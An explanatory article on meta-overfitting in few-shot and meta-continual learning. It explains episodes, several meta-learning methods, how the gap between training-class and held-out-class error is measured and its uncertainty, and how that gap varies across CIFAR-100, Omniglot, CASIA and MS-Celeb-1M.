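# Meta-overfitting in few-shot and meta-continual learning: why the gap between training tasks and held-out tasks widens when task diversity is low

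## What is meta-overfitting?

Meta-learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system trains on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning new ones. An ordinary image classifier learns one fixed problem, such as telling a thousand kinds of object apart, from a very large number of labelled photographs. A meta-learner instead trains on thousands of small problems, each with a few classes and a few examples per class. If the training works, the system can learn from one photograph of each of five unfamiliar things and sort further photographs of them correctly.

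Meta-overfitting occurs when a meta-learner does well on problems made from the classes it trained on but badly on problems made from other classes. It is usually studied in few-shot image classification, which means recognising new categories from a handful of pictures, and most of the vocabulary comes from there.

### One episode, by hand

The unit of practice is the episode. To build one, take miniImageNet, a benchmark that Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, carved out of the much larger ImageNet collection. It has 100 classes with 600 colour photographs each. The split in common use gives 64 classes to training, 16 to checking progress along the way and 20 to the final test. The problem, or task, will be 5-way 1-shot: five classes, with one labelled example of each. (In general an N-way K-shot task has N classes and K labelled examples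 per class.)

1. Draw five of the 64 training classes at random. Suppose they are owl, teapot, lemon, violin and bus.
2. Hand out the labels 1 to 5 at random: violin 1, owl 2, bus 3, lemon 4, teapot 5.
3. Draw one photograph of each class. These five photographs, with their labels, form the support set.
4. Draw other photographs of the same five classes and hide their labels. These form the query set. Fifteen per class, or 75 in all, is the number that Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, used on this benchmark.
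5. Give the model the support set, ask it to label every query, and count. Sixty right out of 75 is 80%. Guessing would get one in five, or 20%.

The next episode draws five classes again and reshuffles the labels. Lemon may come back, but this time as number 2. *Meta-Learning via Feature-Label Memory Network* (2017) explains that if the labels were stable, the model could slowly store in its weights which class goes with which label. With shuffling, "4" has a meaning only within a single episode, so the model has to use the support set to determine which class it stands for.

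There are about 7.6 million ways to choose five classes out of 64, and varying the photographs and the order of the labels produces even more episodes, but they all draw on the same 64 classes.

### Two loops, and a wall between classes

Two kinds of learning go on at once. The inner loop is the learning within one episode, from support set to answers. The outer loop runs across episodes and adjusts how the inner loop works. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, write ω for the knowledge of how to learn and θ for the model that comes out of one episode. With S for the support set and Q for the query set of episode i, the outer loop looks for

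$$\min_{\omega} \sum_i L\big(\theta_i, Q_i\big), \quad \text{where } \theta_i \text{ is what the inner loop produces from } S_i \text{ under } \omega.$$

L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the answers are. The queries serve as a test within an episode, but the outer loop trains on the result. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) write in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* that the test error on sampled tasks serves as the training error of meta-learning.

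When meta-training ends, the outer loop stops and ω stays fixed, but the inner loop continues to run on episodes from the held-out classes. These episodes have the same form as the training episodes, following a principle of Vinyals and colleagues that training and test conditions should match. The match need not be exact. Snell and colleagues got better results on 5-way test episodes by training on 20-way and 30-way episodes than by training on 5-way ones. They conjecture that telling 20 classes apart forces the network to make finer distinctions.

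The final score is informative because no class appears in both the training set and the held-out set. Omniglot, a typical example, contains 20 drawings of each of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. One common split uses 963 characters for training and holds out the other 660. As Son, Lee and Kim (2023) point out in *When Meta-Learning Meets Online and Continual Learning*, memorizing every training drawing would not help a system in the final test.

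### Four ways to use a support set

MAML, the method of Finn and colleagues, learns a starting point. Every episode begins from the same weights θ, takes one or a few gradient steps on the support set, and scores the adjusted weights θ′ on the queries. With one step of size α,

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\theta, S).$$

The outer loop then changes θ so that the adjusted weights would have scored better. Computing this update exactly means differentiating through the gradient step, which requires second derivatives. When Finn and colleagues left out the second derivatives, accuracy on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet fell only from 48.7% to 48.1%.

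Prototypical networks take no gradient steps inside the episode. A network f maps each image to a point in a feature space, and a class's prototype is the average of its support points. A query is assigned to the class with the nearest prototype, with the probability of class k proportional to exp(−d), where d is the distance from the query's point to prototype k. In a 1-shot task, the prototype is the point for the single labelled image. The outer loop trains only f. If f mixes the points of unfamiliar classes together, averaging will not separate them.

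OML and ANML are designed for streams, where examples arrive one after another. Plain MAML works poorly on a stream because it updates every weight on every example, so new classes overwrite old ones. OML (Javed and White, 2019, *Meta-Learning Representations for Continual Learning*) splits the network in two. In the inner loop, the lower part, which computes the features, stays fixed, and gradient steps update only a small prediction part on top. The outer loop trains the features so that these steps cause little forgetting. ANML (Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues, 2020, *Learning to Continually Learn*) adds a gating network that takes the same image and multiplies each feature by a number between 0 and 1. A feature scaled to near 0 contributes little to the answer, and the weights attached to it barely change, so the gate also limits what a new class can overwrite. The gating network changes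 only in the outer loop.

Sequence models take no gradient steps at test time. *Recasting Continual Learning as Sequence Modeling* (Lee, Son and Kim, 2023) writes each episode as a sequence of alternating images and labels that ends with a query image, and trains a Transformer to predict the missing label. The inner loop is then one pass through the network, which updates the model's internal state but not its weights. For a Transformer, that state is a stored key and value for each item so far. This is in-context learning, the same ability that lets a language model pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. *Learning Mamba as a Continual Learner* (Zhao and Gong, 2024) replaces the Transformer with Mamba, a sequence model whose state stays the same size however long the stream is, so it has to compress what it has seen.

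### When the examples arrive in turn

Meta-continual learning applies the same scheme to continual learning, the problem of learning from a changing stream of data without losing what was learned earlier. A standard neural network trained on cats and then on dogs tends to forget what it learned about cats, because the updates for dogs overwrite it. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Meta-continual learning uses many practice streams to train a system to avoid it.

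In the standard setup of Lee and colleagues, each episode draws 20 classes. The learner sees five labelled images of one class, then five of the next, until it has seen all 100 images once, and it cannot revisit any of them. It is then tested on five queries per class, with no hint as to which part of the stream each query belongs to. Random guessing gives 5% accuracy. Zhao and Gong also use 20 classes with five examples each, and when they removed the component that carries information along the stream, accuracy dropped to exactly 5%.

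Other streams are much longer. Javed and White used 200 Omniglot characters with five drawings each, and Beaulieu and colleagues used up to 600 characters with 15 drawings each, or 9,000 consecutive gradient updates. Differentiating through that many updates is impractical, so ANML is meta-trained on shorter sequences. Each inner loop makes 20 updates on a single character, and the outer loop then evaluates the updated model on that character plus 64 random drawings from all the training classes. Meta-training therefore no longer resembles the final test, although the test characters are still held out from training.

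The word "task" has different meanings in few-shot and continual learning. In few-shot learning, a task is a whole small problem, such as telling five classes apart. In continual learning, it is one segment of the stream, and Lee and colleagues, like Beaulieu and colleagues, treat each class as a task. Their "20-task 5-shot" episode is therefore one 20-way 5-shot task in the few-shot sense. Son and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by referring only to episodes. From here on, "task" has the few-shot sense, and a single class is called a class.

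"Training" and "testing" are ambiguous too, since both happen on both sides of the wall. Beaulieu and colleagues proposed a four-part naming:

| | Learning from labelled examples | Scoring on queries |
|---|---|---|
| **Training classes** | meta-training training | meta-training testing (this error drives the outer loop) |
| **Held-out classes** | meta-test training | meta-test testing (this is the final result) |

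The names are exact but cumbersome, so *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2023) uses "demonstrations" and "queries" instead. The grid is still useful because ordinary overfitting and meta-overfitting appear in different parts of it.

### Overfitting one level up

Ordinary overfitting is a gap between a model's performance on the examples it trained on and its performance on new examples of the same classes. For example, Beaulieu and colleagues trained one of their control networks, which had no meta-training, on 600 characters with 15 drawings each, making 20 passes in shuffled order. It reached 99.3% accuracy on the drawings it had trained on and 61.8% on new drawings of the same characters.

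Lee and colleagues define meta-overfitting as the gap between meta-training and meta-test scores. Measured in errors, the gap is the error on held-out tasks minus the error on training tasks, in percentage points. Hospedales and colleagues explain that what the system learned about learning fails to carry over to new tasks because it ties the learner too tightly to solutions that suited the training tasks. They call the problem relatively common, especially when there are few training tasks.

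Every query is new to its own episode, since it is not in the support set, but it may have appeared in earlier episodes. Lee and colleagues meta-trained on 60 classes from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, for 50,000 steps of 16 episodes each. Each class therefore appeared about 267,000 times, and each photograph must have been reused thousands of times. A stricter test would use unseen photographs of the training classes, and failure there would be ordinary overfitting. But a meta-learner can pass that test and still fail on new classes.

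A model can classify new images of its training classes correctly and still fail on new classes. *Toward Better Generalization in Few-Shot Learning through the Meta-Component Combination* (2025) warns that a learned metric, like the one in a prototypical network, may overfit to the structure of the classes seen in training, and uses fruit as an example. Suppose that colour and outline are enough to separate all the fruit in the training set. The outer loop is then rewarded for sharpening those two features but not for developing others. The model can still group a new photograph of a lemon with the other lemons, but it places photographs of five makes of grey car so close together that no support set can separate them.

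Vinyals and colleagues measured something close to this in 2016 by reusing the features of an ordinary ImageNet classifier for 5-way 1-shot tasks. The classifier scored 92.6% on tasks from classes it had trained on and 87.6% on 118 classes removed from training at random. When they instead removed all 118 classes of dog from training and tested on those, accuracy fell to 59.8%. Some of that drop might be because dog breeds look alike, but comparing raw pixels, which involves no training, gave 41.4% on dogs and 43.0% on non-dog classes, so by that crude measure dogs were only slightly harder. Most of the drop seems to come from using features that were never trained to tell dogs apart.

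Meta-learners can do far worse on held-out tasks than on training tasks. On CIFAR-100, one of Lee and colleagues' Transformer variants misclassified 0.1% of queries on training tasks and 83.4% on held-out tasks, where random guessing would misclassify 95%. Such a gap can arise because the model has stopped using the support set or uses it in a way that works only for the training classes.

Some recent papers use "meta-overfitting" in other senses, so their numbers are not directly comparable with the gap between training tasks and held-out tasks. *Learnable Loss Geometries with Mirror Descent for Scalable and Convergent Meta-Learning* (2025) uses it for overfitting to a domain. The system is trained on miniImageNet and tested on images of birds or cars, so the kind of image changes along with the classes. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026) applies the term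 to language-model prompts and compares the validation score used to choose a prompt with the score on a later test. The validation score was higher for all nine variants on one benchmark, by 0.094 on average. This is closer to choosing a prompt that scored well partly by luck than to failing on new classes.

A poor held-out score does not prove meta-overfitting by itself. The Transformer variant that failed badly on CIFAR-100 was also trained on MS-Celeb-1M, a set of photographs of about 100,000 celebrities. There it missed 31.1% of queries on training tasks and 32.4% on held-out ones. Both error rates are high, but the gap of 1.3 percentage points indicates little meta-overfitting.

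## How is the gap between training tasks and held-out tasks measured?

With $E_{\text{train}}$ and $E_{\text{held}}$ for the average errors on training tasks and held-out tasks, the gap defined above can be written as

$$\text{gap} = E_{\text{held}} - E_{\text{train}}.$$

Both averages should come from tasks of the same format. Random guessing gives an error of 80% on a 5-way task and 95% on a 20-way task, so the gap can grow larger on 20-way tasks and is not directly comparable with the gap on 5-way tasks.

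The gap means little without the two errors behind it. Take three invented learners on 5-way tasks:

| Learner | Training error | Held-out error | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| B | 40% | 45% | 5 |
| C | 5% | 35% | 30 |

Learner A has no gap because it performs at chance on both training and held-out tasks. Learner C has six times the gap of B but is the better choice for recognising new classes. The held-out error measures how useful a learner is on new classes, while the gap measures how much of its training performance failed to carry over. Neither measure identifies the cause of the gap, although scoring the queries before the inner loop runs helps to detect memorization.

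Something similar happens with real models. In *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image–text pairs that can classify pictures from class names alone. They adapted it using a few labelled images of some classes, then tested it on those trained classes and on new ones, across ten datasets. Without adaptation, CLIP scored 69.1% on the trained classes and 69.3% on the new ones. Fine-tuning all its weights raised both scores, to 82.7% and 71.3%, a gap of 11.4 points. CoCoOp, which learns a prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, scored 81.5% and 64.4%, a gap of 17.1 points. Its score on the new classes was 4.9 points lower than CLIP's without adaptation.

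The unadapted scores are also a useful control. They are nearly equal, so the two groups of classes were about equally hard for CLIP, and harder test classes cannot explain the gaps. (CLIP may well have met many of these classes in its original training, so "held-out" here only means absent from the adaptation.)

### What to hold out

The mildest test uses new images of the training classes. Call the error on these $E_{\text{new}}$. The gap then splits into two parts:

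$$\text{gap} = (E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{train}}) + (E_{\text{held}} - E_{\text{new}}).$$

The first bracket is ordinary overfitting to particular photographs, and the second is the loss in performance from changing the classes. Separating them requires unused images from the training classes, which few benchmarks provide. In *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, Setlur, Li and Smith (2021) found about 700 unused ImageNet photographs for each miniImageNet training class. For other datasets, they set aside about a fifth of the images in each training class.

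In *Meta-Baseline*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) meta-trained a network from scratch on miniImageNet and tested it on 5-way 1-shot tasks. It scored 86.7% on new images of the training classes and 58.5% on new classes, a gap of 28.2 points. A second network, trained first as an ordinary classifier on all 64 training classes and then meta-trained, scored 86.4% and 63.3%. A test on the training classes alone would have slightly favoured the first network, although it was 4.8 points worse on new classes.

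When random classes of a dataset are held out, the test classes are new, but their images have the same source and style as the training images. Holding out whole groups of related classes makes the test tasks less similar to the training tasks. TieredImageNet sorts 608 ImageNet classes into 34 super-categories and assigns 20 to training, 6 to validation and 8 to testing. In Omniglot, the natural groups are alphabets.

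To test how much splitting classes by super-category matters, Chen and colleagues split the tieredImageNet classes at random instead. Accuracy on held-out 1-shot tasks rose from 69.5% to 80.5%. Some of those 11 points may come from easier test tasks, since five classes picked from eight super-categories probably look more alike than five picked from all 34. A cleaner experiment would change only the training classes.

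Testing on a different dataset makes the held-out tasks differ most from the training tasks. If a model trained on photographs fails on sketches, the cause could be the new classes or the new kind of image, and a single score cannot separate the two.

### New tasks from the same distribution, or from a shifted one?

Much of the theory of meta-learning assumes that training and test tasks are drawn independently from one distribution. Setlur and colleagues argue that the standard class splits violate this assumption, because training and test tasks share no classes. A thousand 5-way training tasks involve 5,000 draws of a class, but in miniImageNet these draws yield at most 64 distinct classes. If all tasks drew from one very large pool of classes, the training tasks should have included far more than 64. If the pool were small, training and test tasks should share many classes. So the test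 tasks must come from a shifted distribution.

Choosing the 64 classes at random does not make the assumption hold, because the random split is over classes and the theory is about tasks. Random selection does make the classes a fair sample of a larger pool, but the sample size is still 64, even with millions of tasks built from those classes.

Which method looks best depends on whether the training and test tasks come from the same distribution. Setlur and colleagues built two benchmarks in which they do. In one, each task is the handwriting of one person, with about 3,500 writers split at random between training and test. In the other, each task is to pick out shoes that have a certain pair of attributes, such as a zip and a high heel. Prototypical networks ranked first or tied for first on both. With only 50 training tasks on the shoes, they beat MetaOptNet-SVM, which fits a support vector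 machine to the support set, by 77.7% to 74.1%. On ordinary miniImageNet 5-shot tasks, the SVM led by 77.7% to 76.2%.

Some training tricks also affect both sides of the gap. Snell and colleagues improved prototypical networks by training on more classes per episode than the test would use. Setlur and colleagues found that this raised accuracy on new classes but lowered it on new images of the training classes. Both changes narrow the part of the gap that comes from new classes, so the narrowing overstates how much the trick improves accuracy on those classes.

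### Learning curves and early stopping

A learning curve plots error against training time. When a learner meta-overfits, its errors on training tasks and on held-out classes both fall at first. Then the error on training tasks keeps falling while the error on held-out classes levels off and starts to rise.

Chen and colleagues plotted curves of this kind for networks already trained as ordinary classifiers. During the meta-learning stage, accuracy on new images of the training classes rose while accuracy on new classes fell. The images were new in both cases, so memorization of the training images could not explain the split, which Chen and colleagues called "class-level overfitting". Larger datasets did not seem to prevent it.

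Experimenters usually respond with early stopping. They reserve a third set of classes for validation, score the model on these throughout training, and keep the snapshot with the best score. This is sensible if the goal is a good model, but it can hide the gap. Suppose a learner has a training error of 25% and a held-out error of 45% at epoch 20, and errors of 5% and 55% at epoch 60. Early stopping keeps epoch 20, so the paper reports a gap of 20 points, although the gap reaches 50 points if training continues to epoch 60. Both figures are correct, but the first describes the model the experimenter kept, and the second describes what the method does with unlimited time on a fixed set of classes. Comparing one method at its best snapshot with another at the end of training mixes the two measures, so it is safer to publish the error curves for the whole training run.

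Early stopping can also select the wrong snapshot of a model, because the validation classes differ from the test classes. Setlur and colleagues found that a prototypical network's test accuracy on miniImageNet began to drop after epoch 30, while its validation accuracy generally held steady or rose. On FC-100, a version of CIFAR-100 split by super-category, the snapshots chosen by validation score were 0.7 to 1.2 points worse than the best snapshots for four methods. Choosing by accuracy on new images of the training classes was no more reliable. It found the best snapshot for a prototypical network on tieredImageNet, but for an SVM-based learner on CIFAR-FS, another split of CIFAR-100, it selected a snapshot with 80.5% accuracy when the best had 82.8%.

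The problem is worse when the test comes from another dataset. In *Improving Meta-Learning Generalization with Activation-Based Early-Stopping*, Guiroy, Pal and colleagues (2022) trained on one dataset and tested on others. Across these pairings, MAML averaged 39.0% with ordinary early stopping and would have averaged 41.1% if stopped at the best moment. Their alternative tracks simple statistics of the network's activations on five unlabelled images from the target dataset, and stops training when these begin to move in the opposite direction from the same statistics on validation images. This raised MAML's average to 40.5%.

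### How wide should the error bars be?

A single few-shot task is a poor measurement. Luo and colleagues found that one model's accuracy on 1-shot tasks built from satellite photographs could be below 50% or above 80%, depending on which images landed in the support set. Researchers therefore average over hundreds or thousands of test episodes. If the accuracies of T episodes have standard deviation σ, the usual 95% interval is

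$$\text{mean} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

The practice is still current: *Few-Shot Learning Pipeline for Monkeypox Skin Disease Classification Using CNN Feature* (2026) computes a close variant from 100 episodes.

The formula assumes that the episodes are independent, but on miniImageNet they all reuse the same 20 test classes and 12,000 photographs. Going from 600 episodes to 10,000 makes the interval four times narrower without adding any photographs. *Exploiting Target Knowledge from MLLMs for Robust Few-Shot Segmentation* (2026) varied the number of test episodes from 1,000 to 20,000 on a task of outlining objects. The score at 1,000 episodes was within a point of the average over all the settings. This is good evidence that the score had stabilized for those test classes, but it doesn't show what the score would be on other classes.

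Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, measured how much the reuse matters. They call the usual interval closed, because it covers only what would happen if someone drew new episodes from the same data. For their open interval they never use an image twice. They build tasks until the test set runs out, then compute the interval from however many tasks they got. Each of their 5-way 5-shot tasks uses 100 images (25 for support and 75 queries), so a small test set runs out quickly. These are their intervals for a simple classifier on top of CLIP's features, with 600 episodes in the closed case:

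| Test set | Images | Closed interval | Open interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 840 | ±0.52 | ±4.50 |
| Aircraft | 1,500 | ±0.85 | ±5.59 |
| Omniglot | 13,180 | ±0.49 | ±0.89 |
| Quickdraw (sketches) | 7.7 million | ±0.66 | ±0.36 |

On the texture images, the usual interval is almost nine times too narrow. On Quickdraw, the open interval is narrower than the usual one because the dataset's millions of sketches are enough for far more than 600 separate tasks.

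Even the open interval is too narrow for measuring meta-overfitting, because the tasks behind it can share classes even though they don't share images. DTD's test set has only seven classes of 120 images each (840 in total), so every 5-way task uses five of the same seven classes.

Setlur and colleagues tested one trained prototypical network on 100 random sets of 20 classes, drawn from 120 ImageNet classes not used in training. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.5 points across the sets, or a 95% range of roughly ±5 points. The usual interval on miniImageNet can be as small as ±0.2 points. A gap measured on 20 held-out classes therefore has an uncertainty of several points, however many episodes are used.

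Comparisons between two methods are somewhat safer when both are tested on the same tasks, which is called pairing. A task that is hard for one method is usually hard for the other, so much of the noise cancels in the difference between their accuracies. On a traffic-sign dataset, Lafargue and colleagues found a correlation of 0.675 between two methods' accuracies. If both are equally variable, the confidence interval for the difference is a little under 60% as wide as it would be with separate tasks. Over nine datasets, pairing raised the number of conclusive comparisons from 57 to 94 out of 135.

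In one case, on the traffic signs, a fine-tuned version of the image model DINO beat a nearest-average classifier on CLIP features under closed intervals, but the paired test on non-overlapping tasks put CLIP ahead. Pairing may not fully explain the reversal. Sampling without reuse also lowered accuracy on this dataset by six points or more, perhaps because classes with many images can still be sampled after the small classes have run out.

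Even with pairing, a comparison still depends on which classes happen to be in the test. Setlur and colleagues compared two learners whose true accuracies over the 120 classes differed by 0.5 points, using random sets of 20 classes and 20,000 tasks per set. The worse learner scored higher in 15% of the sets. With a pool of 552 classes, this happened in 20% of the sets, and in 10% when the true difference was a full point. For two ordinary image classifiers half a point apart, tested on random subsets of their test images, the rate was 3%. With 160 test classes instead of 20, there were no reversals in 100 draws. New methods often claim improvements of about a point on benchmarks with 20 test classes, so some of the published rankings are probably wrong.

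*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) states that "the unit of resampling should follow the unit of variation." *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting dangerous currents in beach videos, applies this rule by resampling its 71 test videos rather than individual frames, since a model tends to succeed or fail on a whole video. For meta-overfitting, the unit is the class. The most direct way to get a realistic error bar is to repeat the whole experiment, including training, on several random splits of the classes and report how much the gap varies. This would also capture the variation due to the choice of training classes, which all the intervals above leave out.

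## How does the choice of dataset change the gap?

Lee and colleagues made the most direct comparison between datasets. They trained seven methods on four datasets with the same recipe and reported both training and held-out errors. On two of the datasets, the same Transformer fit its training tasks almost perfectly, but it got 83% of queries about new classes wrong in one and 0.4% wrong in the other.

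### One recipe, four datasets

CIFAR-100 has the fewest classes, with 60 for training and 40 held out, but it has 600 photographs of each. Omniglot has 963 training characters, with only 20 drawings of each. CASIA contains 3.9 million images of 7,356 handwritten Chinese characters. Lee and colleagues held out 1,000 of these characters at random and kept about 6,400 for training. MS-Celeb-1M has roughly 10 million photographs, and holding out 1,000 of its celebrities leaves about 99,000 for training.

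The rest of the setup was nearly the same across datasets. Every experiment used images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and the same small five-layer network. Episodes had the 20-way 5-shot format described earlier, in which random guessing gives an error of 95%, and meta-training ran for 50,000 steps of 16 episodes each. The held-out scores come from 1,024 episodes, averaged over five training runs.

Three of the methods are variants of ones described earlier. GeMCL is a prototypical network that also estimates how widely each class's points spread. Linear Transformer and Performer replace the Transformer's growing memory with one of fixed size. Each cell below gives the training error and then the held-out error, in percent:

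| Method | CIFAR-100 | Omniglot | CASIA | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 0.0 / 76.6 | 0.0 / 3.8 | 0.2 / 0.4 | 32.5 / 33.6 |
| GeMCL | 0.0 / 76.6 | 0.0 / 3.8 | 0.2 / 0.4 | 32.1 / 33.3 |
| OML | 0.6 / 89.9 | 0.1 / 24.8 | 2.8 / 3.2 | 41.8 / 42.5 |
| ANML | 0.4 / 88.1 | 0.0 / 31.0 | 3.7 / 4.3 | 43.8 / 44.8 |
| Transformer | 0.0 / 82.8 | 0.0 / 13.7 | 0.3 / 0.4 | 29.1 / 30.0 |
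| Linear Transformer | 0.1 / 83.4 | 0.0 / 36.0 | 0.4 / 0.7 | 31.1 / 32.4 |
| Performer | 0.0 / 82.9 | 0.1 / 37.1 | 0.5 / 0.7 | 32.5 / 33.7 |

On CIFAR-100 and Omniglot, every method's error on training queries was at most 0.6%, so the gap nearly equals the held-out error. It ranges from 77 to 89 points on CIFAR-100 and from 4 to 37 on Omniglot. On the two large datasets, it never exceeds 1.3 points. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference between CIFAR-100 and Omniglot to CIFAR-100's less diverse classes.

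The CASIA results are the most informative because their small gaps do not come from a poor fit to the training tasks. The Transformer missed only 0.3% of queries on training characters and 0.4% on new ones. MS-Celeb-1M is weaker evidence because training errors were between 29% and 44%, so no method had come close to fitting the training tasks. Longer training or a larger model might lower the training error and produce a gap that isn't visible at 50,000 steps.

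The gap is also slightly larger on MS-Celeb-1M than on CASIA for every method, although MS-Celeb-1M has about sixteen times as many training classes. The gap can't exceed the held-out error, which limits it to 0.4 points for the Transformer on CASIA. In relative terms, the gap is larger on CASIA, where moving to new classes roughly doubled the prototypical network's error from a very low base, compared with a 3% increase on MS-Celeb-1M. With numbers this small, the two large datasets are best treated as tied.

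The choice of dataset also changes which method performs best. On Omniglot, OML has a lower held-out error than the Linear Transformer (24.8% against 36.0%), but on CASIA the Linear Transformer has less than a quarter of OML's error. The ordinary Transformer is ten points worse than the prototypical network on Omniglot, level with it on CASIA and 3.6 points better on MS-Celeb-1M. Comparing methods only on Omniglot would mostly measure how well each works with too few classes or drawings, and could easily lead a researcher to pick the wrong one for a large dataset.

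The shortage affects larger networks more. When Lee and colleagues replaced the five-layer image network with an 18-layer ResNet, the Transformer's held-out error on Omniglot rose from 13.7% to 25.5% and the Linear Transformer's from 36.0% to 63.6%. OML's rose only from 24.8% to 27.7%. On CASIA, the same change moved no method's error by more than 0.2 points. The gap on a dataset therefore depends on the model, and a dataset that is large enough for a small network may be too small for a big one.

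Two training choices probably exaggerate the gap on the small datasets. Lee and colleagues used no data augmentation (the usual practice of flipping, cropping or recolouring training images to add variety), and they tuned the training settings mainly on CASIA, then reused most of them on the other datasets. Some of the older methods needed separate tuning to reach even a reasonable score. The gap on CIFAR-100 is 77 points, and a training setup designed for that dataset would presumably narrow it but still leave much of it in place.

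### An apparent replication

Zhao and Gong appear to confirm these results. The 2026 version of their paper compares five architectures trained from scratch on the same four datasets, and every one stays below 19% accuracy on CIFAR-100:

| Method | CIFAR-100 | Omniglot | CASIA | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OML | 10.1 | 75.2 | 96.8 | 57.5 |
| Transformer | 17.2 | 86.3 | 99.6 | 70.0 |
| Linear Transformer | 16.6 | 64.0 | 99.3 | 67.6 |
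| Performer | 17.1 | 62.9 | 99.3 | 66.3 |
| Mamba | 18.3 | 87.7 | 99.5 | 68.1 |

The table gives held-out accuracies in percent. Zhao and Gong almost certainly copied the first four rows from Lee and colleagues, who had published the same results as errors three years before, instead of running the methods again. Each of the sixteen accuracies in those rows equals 100 minus the published error, to the last digit, and all sixteen standard deviations match too. New training runs would not reproduce them exactly. Zhao and Gong write only that they follow the earlier settings. Reusing published baselines is normal, but it means that only one of the table's five rows is new evidence.

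The Mamba row is still worth having, because it comes from a different architecture and a different group. An earlier version of the paper also gave Mamba's accuracy on training tasks, which was 99.9% on CIFAR-100, 100.0% on Omniglot, 99.8% on CASIA and 69.4% on MS-Celeb-1M. The gaps are therefore 81.6, 12.3, 0.3 and 1.3 points, very close to the Transformer's 82.8, 13.7, 0.1 and 0.9. Zhao and Gong suggest the same cause as Lee and colleagues, the small number of training classes in CIFAR-100, and they hedge it with "may". (With image features from a large pre-trained network, their Mamba reached 67.1% on CIFAR-100, so 60 classes are not a hard limit when the features come from somewhere else.)

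### How often does the learner see the same thing?

All four datasets got the same amount of meta-training, so the smaller ones had to repeat themselves more. How much more takes only some arithmetic, which is not in the paper. Fifty thousand steps of 16 episodes make 800,000 episodes, and with 20 classes in each that is 16 million appearances of a class. With C training classes, the average class appears

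$$\frac{800{,}000 \times 20}{C} = \frac{16{,}000{,}000}{C} \text{ times.}$$

Each appearance uses ten images, five for support and five as queries. If a class has m images, the average image therefore appears 160,000,000 / (C × m) times. The results, next to two of the gaps, are:

| Dataset | Training classes | Images per class | Appearances per class | Appearances per image | Gap, prototypical network | Gap, Transformer |
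|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60 | 600 | 267,000 | 4,400 | 76.6 | 82.8 |
| Omniglot | 963 | 20 | 16,600 | 8,300 | 3.8 | 13.7 |
| CASIA | 6,400 | 530 | 2,500 | 47 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 99,000 | 100 | 160 | 16 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The figures in the last two rows are rounded. Those for MS-Celeb-1M are less exact than the rest because Lee and colleagues dropped every celebrity with fewer than 20 photographs, so the true number of classes is somewhat below 99,000 and the number of appearances is somewhat above 160.

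Image repetition alone does not explain the gap. If it did, Omniglot would have the largest gap, because each of its drawings appeared about 8,300 times, nearly twice as often as each photograph in CIFAR-100. Omniglot's gap is instead smaller for all seven methods, and for the prototypical network it is a twentieth the size.

How often each class is repeated matches the gaps better. Each class appears sixteen times as often with CIFAR-100 as with Omniglot, and between six and seven times as often with Omniglot as with CASIA. The gap shrinks in the same order, from CIFAR-100 to Omniglot to CASIA. Only the step from CASIA to MS-Celeb-1M breaks the pattern, and the gaps there are too small to mean much.

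Because the total number of appearances is always 16 million, the number of classes determines how often each class appears, so the two are not separate evidence. Sixty classes may be too few to learn from however briefly the learner trains on them, or they may do harm only because the learner sees them so often over 800,000 episodes. If repetition is the problem, stopping after a twentieth of the training should remove much of the gap on CIFAR-100 without reducing accuracy on new classes. If 60 classes are simply too few, the held-out error will be high throughout training. Lee and colleagues published only the errors at the end of training, which are consistent with both explanations.

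A shortage of distinct episodes does not explain the gap. There are about 4.2 quadrillion ways to choose 20 classes out of 60, so a learner that draws 800,000 of these sets will almost never draw the same one twice. It still ends with a gap of around 80 points.

Image repetition may also contribute more to the gap than the table suggests. Part of the gap may be ordinary overfitting to particular photographs, and that part could be large on CIFAR-100, where training made 4,400 passes over 36,000 unaugmented photographs. Measuring it would require a score on unseen photographs of the 60 training classes, which Lee and colleagues did not report. Omniglot shows that heavy repetition is not enough to produce a gap of 80 points, but repetition could still be harmful with photographs, which vary far more than pen strokes and give a network more accidental detail to memorize.

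### Are the datasets comparable in other ways?

The datasets differ in more than class count. *Learning to Continually Learn with the Bayesian Principle* (2024) attributes the severe meta-overfitting on Omniglot to the dataset's "small size" of 1,600 classes and 32,000 images, but it doesn't separate the effects of the two numbers. CASIA is larger on both counts, with almost seven times as many training classes and more than 26 times as many images per class.

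CIFAR-100 and CASIA make a better pair for this purpose because they have nearly the same number of images per class, 600 and about 530. CASIA has about a hundred times as many classes, and the Transformer's gap falls from 82.8 points on CIFAR-100 to 0.1 on CASIA. Images per class can't account for that drop. But CIFAR-100 consists of small, blurry photographs of animals, vehicles and household objects, while CASIA consists of handwriting on a plain background, so the type of image becomes the confounding factor instead.

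How much of the difference comes from the difficulty of the images? Lee and colleagues supply a rough control, although they included it for another reason. They trained an ordinary network from scratch on the support images of a single held-out episode, all available at once, with no meta-training. Its error shows how hard the new classes are for a learner that brings no experience:

| | CIFAR-100 | Omniglot | CASIA | MS-Celeb-1M |
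|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no meta-training | 73.3 | 35.0 | 41.7 | 63.3 |
| Transformer, held-out error | 82.8 | 13.7 | 0.4 | 30.0 |
| Prototypical network, held-out error | 76.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 33.6 |

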